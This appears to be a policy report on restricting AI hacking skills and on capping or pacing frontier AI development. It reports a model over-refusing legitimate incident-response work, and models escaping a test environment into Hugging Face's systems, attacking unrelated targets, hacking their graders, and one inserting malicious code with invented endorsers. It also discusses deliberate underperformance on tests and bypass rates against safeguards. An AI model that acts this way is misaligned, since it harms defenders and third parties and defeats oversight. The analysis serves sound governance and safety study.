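Withholding hacking skills may hurt defenders most during an attack. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. People responding to such an intrusion have to work out what the attacker did and examine the tools it left behind, so their questions can look a lot like an attacker's.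 Anthropic counts incident response as legitimate defensive work, yet it found that Fable 5 blocked significantly more defensive work of this general kind than Opus 5 did. A team that keeps getting refusals in an emergency has good reason to switch to an open-weight model.

Anthropic's main remedy is to check who is asking. Security professionals can apply for versions with fewer blocks, and since October Anthropic has offered three levels of access. This helps organisations that plan ahead, but a small company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night may not have applied.

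Anthropic has also tried giving people the results of a model's work without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an arrangement in which business customers can have Mythos 5 scan code they own. They get back a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't ask the model to write an exploit. Restricting permissions in this way seems promising for routine checks, but it is less useful to an investigator who doesn't yet know what to ask for.

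### How long the advantage lasted

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which was substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of the company's hacking tests. Three weeks later it released Opus 5.5, which matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in its system card. Either Anthropic had resumed cyber training for the Opus line, abandoning the limit, or general progress had closed the gap without that training. Customers could now buy an Opus model with Mythos-level hacking ability, behind classifiers, less than six months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release.

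Cheaper models were also improving. Sonnet 5, which was less capable than Opus 5, had completed no exploits on ExploitBench. Its successor, Sonnet 5.5, was the first Sonnet released with the cyber safeguards Anthropic had reserved for its best models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5*).

The larger problem came from outside Anthropic. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, could also build complete exploits by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and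 colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from the model too.

Anthropic's restrictions gave defenders a head start of about five months over anyone relying on open-weight models. Project Glasswing's partners used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This was a real benefit, but its size depends on how many of those flaws maintainers fixed before September.

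The limit on the Opus models probably contributed less than the restriction on Mythos. Glasswing's partners needed a strong model and would have had access to one whatever Anthropic did with Opus. The limit meant that the public had somewhat less help with exploits for a few months.

### Withholding training compared with blocking use

Blocking worked far better than withholding training against ordinary requests. In the CyberGym test, a model gets a description of a known vulnerability and has to reproduce it. Mythos 5 succeeded 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8, without cyber training, 78.1%. CyberScoop reports that turning on Opus 4.8's safeguards reduced its success rate to 1%. Even if the missing training explains the whole difference between the two models, it lowered the success rate by less than six percentage points, while the safeguards lowered it by 77.

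But those safeguards let Anthropic's automated attacker complete 57% of its tasks. Classifiers also give no protection if someone steals a model's parameters. A thief who took Fable 5 would have Mythos 5, while a stolen Opus 5 would still be noticeably worse at exploits.

Anthropic apparently didn't consider withholding training sufficient, since it also put classifiers on all three limited models and made them stricter for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.8 on a narrow range of hacking tasks. Withholding the training may still have helped by allowing looser classifiers than Fable 5's, which would have spared legitimate users many interruptions. That benefit is hard to separate from the effect of Anthropic's growing experience with its classifiers. Fable 5.1, a much better hacker than Opus 5, was also allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, although its classifiers still intervened more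 often.

The best argument for withholding a skill is that the limit still works when the safeguards are off, as they were in July when Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project during AISI's test. This particular limit probably would not have prevented that attack, because submitting malicious code and inventing people to vouch for it requires programming, planning and some skill at persuasion, all of which Anthropic had left in Opus 5.

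## Measuring capability in order to cap it

Anthropic could leave hacking practice out of Opus 5's training without deciding how capable the model should be overall. A general cap requires that decision, because someone has to choose a number that no model may exceed and then check models against it. Capability has no agreed unit, so the number has to describe something that usually rises with capability. Developers like to publish high scores, but a cap would give them a reason to want low ones.

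### Training compute

The oldest candidate is training compute. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this rule, training each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* on 550 billion tokens of text took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would allow over 4,000 times as many.

Compute was a sensible first measure of capability. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of all training compute, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a more capable model. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training starts, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and it is roughly comparable across companies. But governments mostly used compute to select models for extra scrutiny, not to cap them. Caps need a more accurate measure,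 because a misplaced cap bans a harmless model or permits a dangerous one, while a slightly misplaced threshold for scrutiny wastes some of a regulator's time.

The main trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If so, the value of a fixed amount of compute, measured at the efficiency of the day the cap began, is

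effective compute = operations × 6ᵗ

where *t* is the number of years since then. For a cap of 10²⁶ operations, that gives:

| Years since the cap began | Effective compute under a fixed cap | Cap needed to hold capability still |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

After two years, a developer who obeyed the cap could build a model that once took 36 times the permitted compute. A regulator could lower the cap on a schedule, but would need to know the rate of improvement. The right cap after two years would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ if the true rate were threefold a year, and 10²⁴ if it were tenfold. A falling cap would also affect more people over time. By the third year, it would be only about twenty times the compute used to train one of the modestly sized research models in *Deep Ignorance*.

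A cap of 10²⁶ training operations would already be too loose to restrain some frontier models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, repeated the disclosure the same day. Outsiders had estimated much higher figures, so a regulator relying on them might have thought the cap was stopping models that were well under it.

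Some operations also add far more capability than others. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably made by training GPT-4o further in reasoning and having it generate more reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

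Developers can also do some of the work outside the training run that a rule counts. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the compute. Rules typically count only the small model's own training toward its total. Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, a developer could use 9 × 10²⁵ to train the large model and the same number to train the small one, and both would be legal. A similar problem arises when one model writes training text for another. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about a quarter as much computation as pretraining. The EU's act counts that computation, but President Biden's executive order, since revoked, did not.

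A model's abilities also depend on what people attach to it after training. Claude Code gives a Claude model access to files and programming tools, which makes the model much better at programming without any more training compute.

A regulator could keep up with changes in pretraining efficiency alone by revising the cap. Epoch AI is more worried that the whole process of building a model is changing, and that nobody knows how much each part contributes. It still considers compute useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Caputo (2025) made a related argument in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, when pretraining seemed to be stalling and companies were turning to models that reason for longer in use. Pretraining has since sped up again, at least at OpenAI, so a regulator who rewrote the rules around reasoning in 2025 might now be rewriting them again.

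### Pretraining loss

A cap on pretraining loss would deal with the efficiency problem. If a developer learns to get more out of the same compute, the model predicts held-out text better, its loss falls, and the improvement counts towards the cap. For a text of *N* tokens, the usual measure of loss (cross-entropy) is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ* | *x₁* … *xᵢ₋₁*)

perplexity = *eᴸ*

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. If a model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 to three successive tokens, *L* would be 0.92 and the perplexity 2.5. Roughly, the model would predict as well as someone choosing among two and a half equally likely options each time. Lower values mean better predictions, so capping capability would mean setting a minimum loss.

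Some evidence for this approach existed before anyone proposed it as a rule. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers should study the appearance of new abilities in terms of loss, not model size or training compute. In their experiments, models with the same loss performed similarly even when they differed in size and amount of training text.

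In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed slowing AI development through common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then move on to the next. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives his example of a suitable milestone, a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work.

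Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, measured on code from inside the company:

| Model | Log-perplexity | What arrived with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

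Log-perplexity equals *L* if the logarithm is natural and the average is over tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads OpenAI's chart this way. On his reading, the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% at a log-perplexity of 0.76. With base-2 logarithms, the same log-perplexities would correspond to 50%, 53% and 59%.

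These differences look small because they are measured per token. If Raschka is right about the units, the model at 0.76 would typically give a 100-token passage about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 gave it.

Pachocki favors loss because tests of particular skills quickly go out of date, while OpenAI has used loss for years and new abilities have kept arriving as it fell. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks it possible that nobody is testing for them. A cap based on loss has an advantage here, because a cap based on tests can only cover abilities that someone has thought to test. But a limit at 0.70 would not correspond to any known danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

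*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a note for METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one, which would leave little time to negotiate a limit before developers passed it.

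*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by thezvi on Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's apparent acceleration is an artefact of measurement. Although thezvi doubts this, OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of held-out data.

He also raises the concern that the way OpenAI divides text into tokens changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total loss on a document is 1,000. If the system splits the document into 1,000 tokens, the average loss per token is 1.00. If it splits it into 900 longer tokens, the average is 1.11, although the model has predicted the document equally well. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, and a shared cap would need some rule like that.

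Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each company measures loss on its own data. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the forecasting group AI Futures Project think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset. They are more worried about manipulation.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a company could build an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that at once, but a company could use a subtler trick, such as raising the model's loss on one token in a hundred by 20. This would raise the average loss by 0.20, so a model with a loss of 0.76 would score 0.96, worse than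 GPT-4.

To catch this, auditors could read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to recover any ability the company had hidden. They would also have to decide what counts as cheating, because a company might have good technical reasons for changes that could make the loss look worse, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once or dividing text in a new way.

### Similar loss, different capability

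On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, thanked Pachocki for sharing data that companies usually keep secret, and praised loss as a research tool. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises: loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the figure by changing the mix of training or the format of the test, and a cap could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

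His evidence for the first drawback is a comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A floor of 0.89 on loss would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's own models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. (Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, so the Claude figures can't go in the same column.)

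This is strong evidence against using loss alone to cap capability. thezvi notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had hardly improved on GPT-4's pretraining, although it came almost three years later. A cap set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress between the two models.

Pretraining still matters. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points more than GPT-4o without the reasoning training that produced o3, so a lower loss did bring more capability. Kaplan says loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper ...". According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge and later training lets the model use it. If a model needs better pretraining before reinforcement learning can improve it much further, a cap on loss would eventually limit the gains from both.

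Nobody knows how soon that would happen. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build still more capable systems under the same cap.

The third drawback Kaplan raises matters most for safety. A developer who couldn't improve pretraining might rely more on reinforcement learning, which can reward shortcuts the developer never intended. The model might then misbehave more often, while the cap would limit only part of its capability. This fear is reasonable, but according to oaoage, Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial, and says that a reliable science of alignment doesn't exist yet.

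*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another of Anthropic's objections, which is that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. A rival could steal it, or a company that left the agreement could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would rather limit research on pretraining methods as well.

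They still favour a cap on loss, even in the form Pachocki proposed, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. An overhang does more harm than good only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. If companies raise a limit gradually, the overhang may never cause a sudden jump. They see the cap's neglect of reinforcement learning as a reason to add further limits, not to reject this one. That seems right unless the cap makes training riskier, as Kaplan fears, or people lose interest in further limits once they have the first.

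### Combined capability scores

Capability tests include the effects of reinforcement learning, so a cap based on them would have treated o3 and GPT-4.5 the other way round. A limit of 145 on Anthropic's index would have banned o3 and allowed GPT-4.5.

A single test won't do for this purpose, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues solved this by putting models and tests on one scale. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a test is

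score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer can find the values that best fit the results from many overlapping tests. Researchers can then compare an old model with a new one even if the two never took the same test, as long as other models' results link their tests.

The scale depends on that formula. With *a* = 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50%, a model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%. The formula makes the steps on the scale equal, but they may not match equal steps in usefulness, and are even less likely to match equal steps in danger. A regulator who raised a cap from 150 to 155 could not assume that this would add as much risk as raising it from 145 to 150 had.

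Measured capability also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the time when reasoning models appeared, and found none on one of its four metrics. That metric used WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may be why progress on that metric stayed steady. A combined score also averages over skills, so a model that is exceptional at biology but weak elsewhere could stay under a cap.

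Under a cap, companies would have a reason to test their models badly. They could give a model poor instructions, too little time or none of the tools it would have in use, then accurately report the low score. Marketing gives companies the opposite incentive, to inflate scores, and having outsiders run the tests is one way to deal with either problem. A model that underperforms on purpose is harder to deal with. A cap might give a misaligned model a new reason to do so, since a high score could stop its developer from deploying it. A model can't change how much compute was used to train it, and a freshly pretrained model that only predicts text seems less likely than a finished one to underperform deliberately.

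### The length of tasks

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is easier to interpret than a combined score. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A cap could in principle prohibit models with a time horizon of more than, say, 24 hours.

Nobody could have enforced a 24-hour limit on time horizon in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could have been at less than a quarter of the limit or at nearly three times the limit. METR had few very long tasks, had guessed rather than measured how long people would need for many of them, and was running out of tasks that the model couldn't do.

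METR's November update added harder tasks, covering far longer work and more open-ended problems, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an article in *MIT Technology Review*. KIberblick reports that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, so tasks that take experts twelve hours each have to be replaced a year later with tasks that take 120 hours, or three working weeks. Making each new task costs more, and so does finding out how long a person would need to complete it.

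Kinniment and colleagues focus on abilities that could speed up AI research, which are also the abilities that most need measuring for a general cap. Some of these abilities involve judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results suggest that models still lack something a good researcher has. They also help explain why capability is hard to measure. A computer can check whether a program works, but METR's staff had to judge whether a proposed test was any good. Human judges are slow and can disagree, and a company could easily dispute a cap based on their opinion.

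The four measures differ in ways that matter to whoever runs the cap:

| Measure | When the result is available | Effect of reinforcement learning | Comparable between developers? | Easy way to stay under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly known before training | Counted, but often undervalued | Yes, if they count the same things | More efficient training |
| Pretraining loss | After pretraining, though developers can forecast it | Left out | Only with shared data and units | Worse prediction of the test text |
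| Combined capability score | After training | Included | Yes, with the same tests and the same effort | Underperformance, by the model or its testers |
| Time horizon | After training | Included | Yes, with the same tasks and the same effort | The same |

A test can only show that a model is over the limit once the model exists. By then someone could steal it, or the company could use it for its own research. A cap on compute or forecast loss can stop a training run before it starts.

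A rule could combine these measures by requiring a model to stay within a limit on each one. A floor of 0.89 on loss and a limit of 145 on the index would have stopped both GPT-4.5 and o3. According to Faisal, Kaplan supports sharing data on loss, but would base pacing on a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can get past safety monitoring, and an estimate of how far AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside the companies, because outsiders often can't use the most capable models.

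### Measuring the acceleration of AI research

The last of Kaplan's measures is the closest to what he and Pachocki fear, that AI systems will soon do most of the research that produces their successors. It is also very hard to quantify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate for Anthropic that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work on AI research probably caused most of the acceleration.

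If a rule had required Anthropic to stop at a factor of two, this estimate could not have settled whether the company had reached it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even with access to that evidence, METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

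### Limits that need no capability score

Some proposals try to slow AI development without measuring how capable any model is. One would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable, with the rest going to other work such as safety research or serving customers. Such a limit is simple to state, and companies already keep records of what their computers are doing.

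But limiting the share of compute that a company spends on capability research doesn't limit the total amount. If a company cut that share from 60% to 20% and then tripled its total compute, it would do as much capability research as before. The company would also have to classify its work honestly. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could reasonably put it in either category. Larsen and colleagues note that this approach also creates an overhang, because a company could switch the computers back to capability research and progress would jump.

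Another proposal is an age limit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that companies should not use an internal model that advances the frontier for AI research until a set number of days after its training, as Faisal reports. This restricts the model's permissions and leaves its own capability alone, but it should slow the arrival of the next one. Suppose that a new model lets researchers work *s* times as fast as they could with its predecessor, and that they must wait *d* days before using it. As long as the wait is over before they finish the next model, that model arrives later by

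delay = *d* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If a model doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would delay its successor by 30 days. If it made research only 20% faster, the delay would be 10 days. The rule therefore causes the longest delays when new models speed up research the most, which is when a delay is most valuable. The wait also gives the company time to test a model before relying on it.

An auditor could check a date more easily than a capability score, although companies would have to agree on when training ends. Many models go through several rounds of further training, and a company might argue that a lightly updated version was still the old model. It might also try to evade the rule by having the new model train a smaller one, then using that for research. Larsen and colleagues point out that such delays leave a company with a more capable model in reserve, so breaking the rule would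 bring an immediate advantage.

A company can also start training later. In late November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about AI systems improving themselves. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 30% in six weeks.

The most direct approach is to limit assessed risk. A company would have to stop, or add safeguards, whenever the assessed chance of serious harm was too high. Such a rule could take into account better alignment and tighter permissions, which none of the other measures reflect, and it wouldn't penalise a highly capable model that was safe. Pachocki's proposal has an element of this, since when developers could pass a limit would depend on progress in monitoring.

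Assessed risk also depends more on opinion than the other measures do. Larsen and colleagues consider a cap on perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because perplexity is at least a concrete number. METR's October reviewers accepted Anthropic's low estimate of misalignment risk but did not trust Anthropic's methods to detect a higher risk. Under a rule that allowed development while assessed risk was low, Anthropic could have continued.

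## Imposing a general cap when rivals may not follow

A developer that holds back alone gives its rivals a chance to pass it. So even if capability can be measured well, a general cap only works if enough developers obey it. Proposals differ mainly in who would impose the cap: the companies themselves, a national government or several governments together.

### Limits that developers set for themselves

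In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down AI development. The first was that AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mostly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, attacked targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the software that graded them. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

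He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, which doesn't depend on anyone else.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) asks for a federal law that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. If a new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays the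 next model by only about a week.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. At 14 days each, six waits would total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because research would continue with older models. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and says it may get longer.

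Anthropic's other measures are more substantial. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Amodei considers even the six-week delay to its next model very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, one company can't slow down much further without falling behind its rivals.

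OpenAI wants a shared limit for the same reason. In the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

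Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) was blunter, calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. That is a little unfair, since OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September even though this hurt its competitive position. But a limit with no specified level, no one to check compliance and no penalty wouldn't make OpenAI accountable in Bovens's sense, and rivals would have little reason to trust it.

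Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and observes that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. Any rule that keeps companies in their current positions benefits the one in the lead.

Anthropic's lobbying also worried critics. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it already was. Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic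 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft doesn't refute Amodei's case for pacing, but it is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules.

### Limits in American law

A government can bind every developer in its territory at once. As of early December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills to consider, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) judges the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, to be the strongest and the first to deal directly with the pace of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier development, such as compute. The centre could also require a set level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI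 research.

The other two bills are mainly about which models are safe enough to release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. A company could comply with release rules while using a much stronger model internally to build the next one, so such rules are a poor substitute for limits on growth.

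The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. If the length of task that models can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in those 18 months. A limit that looked strict when Congress voted could be far below what the best models could already do when it took effect. The centre would then have to choose between making companies roll back their models and raising the limit.

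Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. *Reason* magazine argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists. A narrow definition of precursors could let a developer reach superintelligence by a route the drafters didn't foresee, while a broad one would ban useful products. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

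California may act first. SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in December, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers spend on frontier research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. Both limits would start on 1 April 2027, but the bill doesn't yet specify how large the share or how long the wait would be. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill but admits that a year earlier he would have feared that officials would implement such a bill badly or too aggressively.

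Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, also support the bill, and advised one of its sponsors. They hope, quite optimistically, that it might gain a year. They worry most that companies could do their research with smaller models, because the bill exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. If training methods become six times as efficient every year, an exempt model could match one trained with 10²⁶ operations about 15 months later. Independent checks on how companies divided their compute would begin only in October 2028, a year and a half after the limits begin.

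Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states can go further. SB 27 may test whether Anthropic still holds that view when a state proposes something costly.

### Limits by international agreement

The caps that governments might impose together range from above the level of today's models to far below it. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed one of the looser versions in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would let developers use at most 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it. The second limit matters because a model can also become more capable by reasoning more when it is used. Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through security features in the chips themselves. His training cap is at least ten times what Anthropic used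 for most of its 2026 models, so that cap alone would not have stopped those models.

A treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is far stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. That range includes the training runs for the research models in *Deep Ignorance*, which were far too weak to endanger anyone.

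To enforce this, the coalition would have to find the world's AI chips. Intelligence and police agencies would trace sales, monitor electricity use and listen to whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new chips from the few companies that can make them. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

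If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach 10²². Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore train a model that required approval without getting it, but would struggle to train a prohibited one. Ten such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ operations in six months, so inspectors would also need to detect people buying chips in small lots.

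If training methods kept improving sixfold a year, then in about two and a half years a training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁶ at the start. Scher and colleagues therefore propose also restricting research on better methods. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

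The coalition would first impose sanctions, visa bans and chip export controls on countries that refused to comply, and could escalate to disrupting a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. They thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but expected advances in AI to make it less effective.

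### Four ways to slow American developers

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options the United States could adopt alone and recommends starting with the simplest. The first, which the Project sees as a stopgap, is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers. Companies would keep earning money, and auditors would not have to judge which research was dangerous. But companies could generate training data in advance, and their staff could go on finding ways to run models more efficiently.

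Under the second option, a company would spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. To avoid getting around this limit through its customers, the company would agree not to train on their data or buy AI-generated data from anyone else.

Because safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart, auditors would only check that the company had published the code and results from its safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used this 25% to improve its models would pay for the whole discovery and share it with every competitor. But it might keep its best methods out of its safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to its real models. The Project would start with a 5% minimum and raise it once the publication rules worked.

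The Project assumes that safety work would still produce some discoveries that advance capabilities, equivalent to spending another 5% of compute on capability research, for an effective total of 10%. A company could still offset its smaller share by buying more compute, so the government would measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

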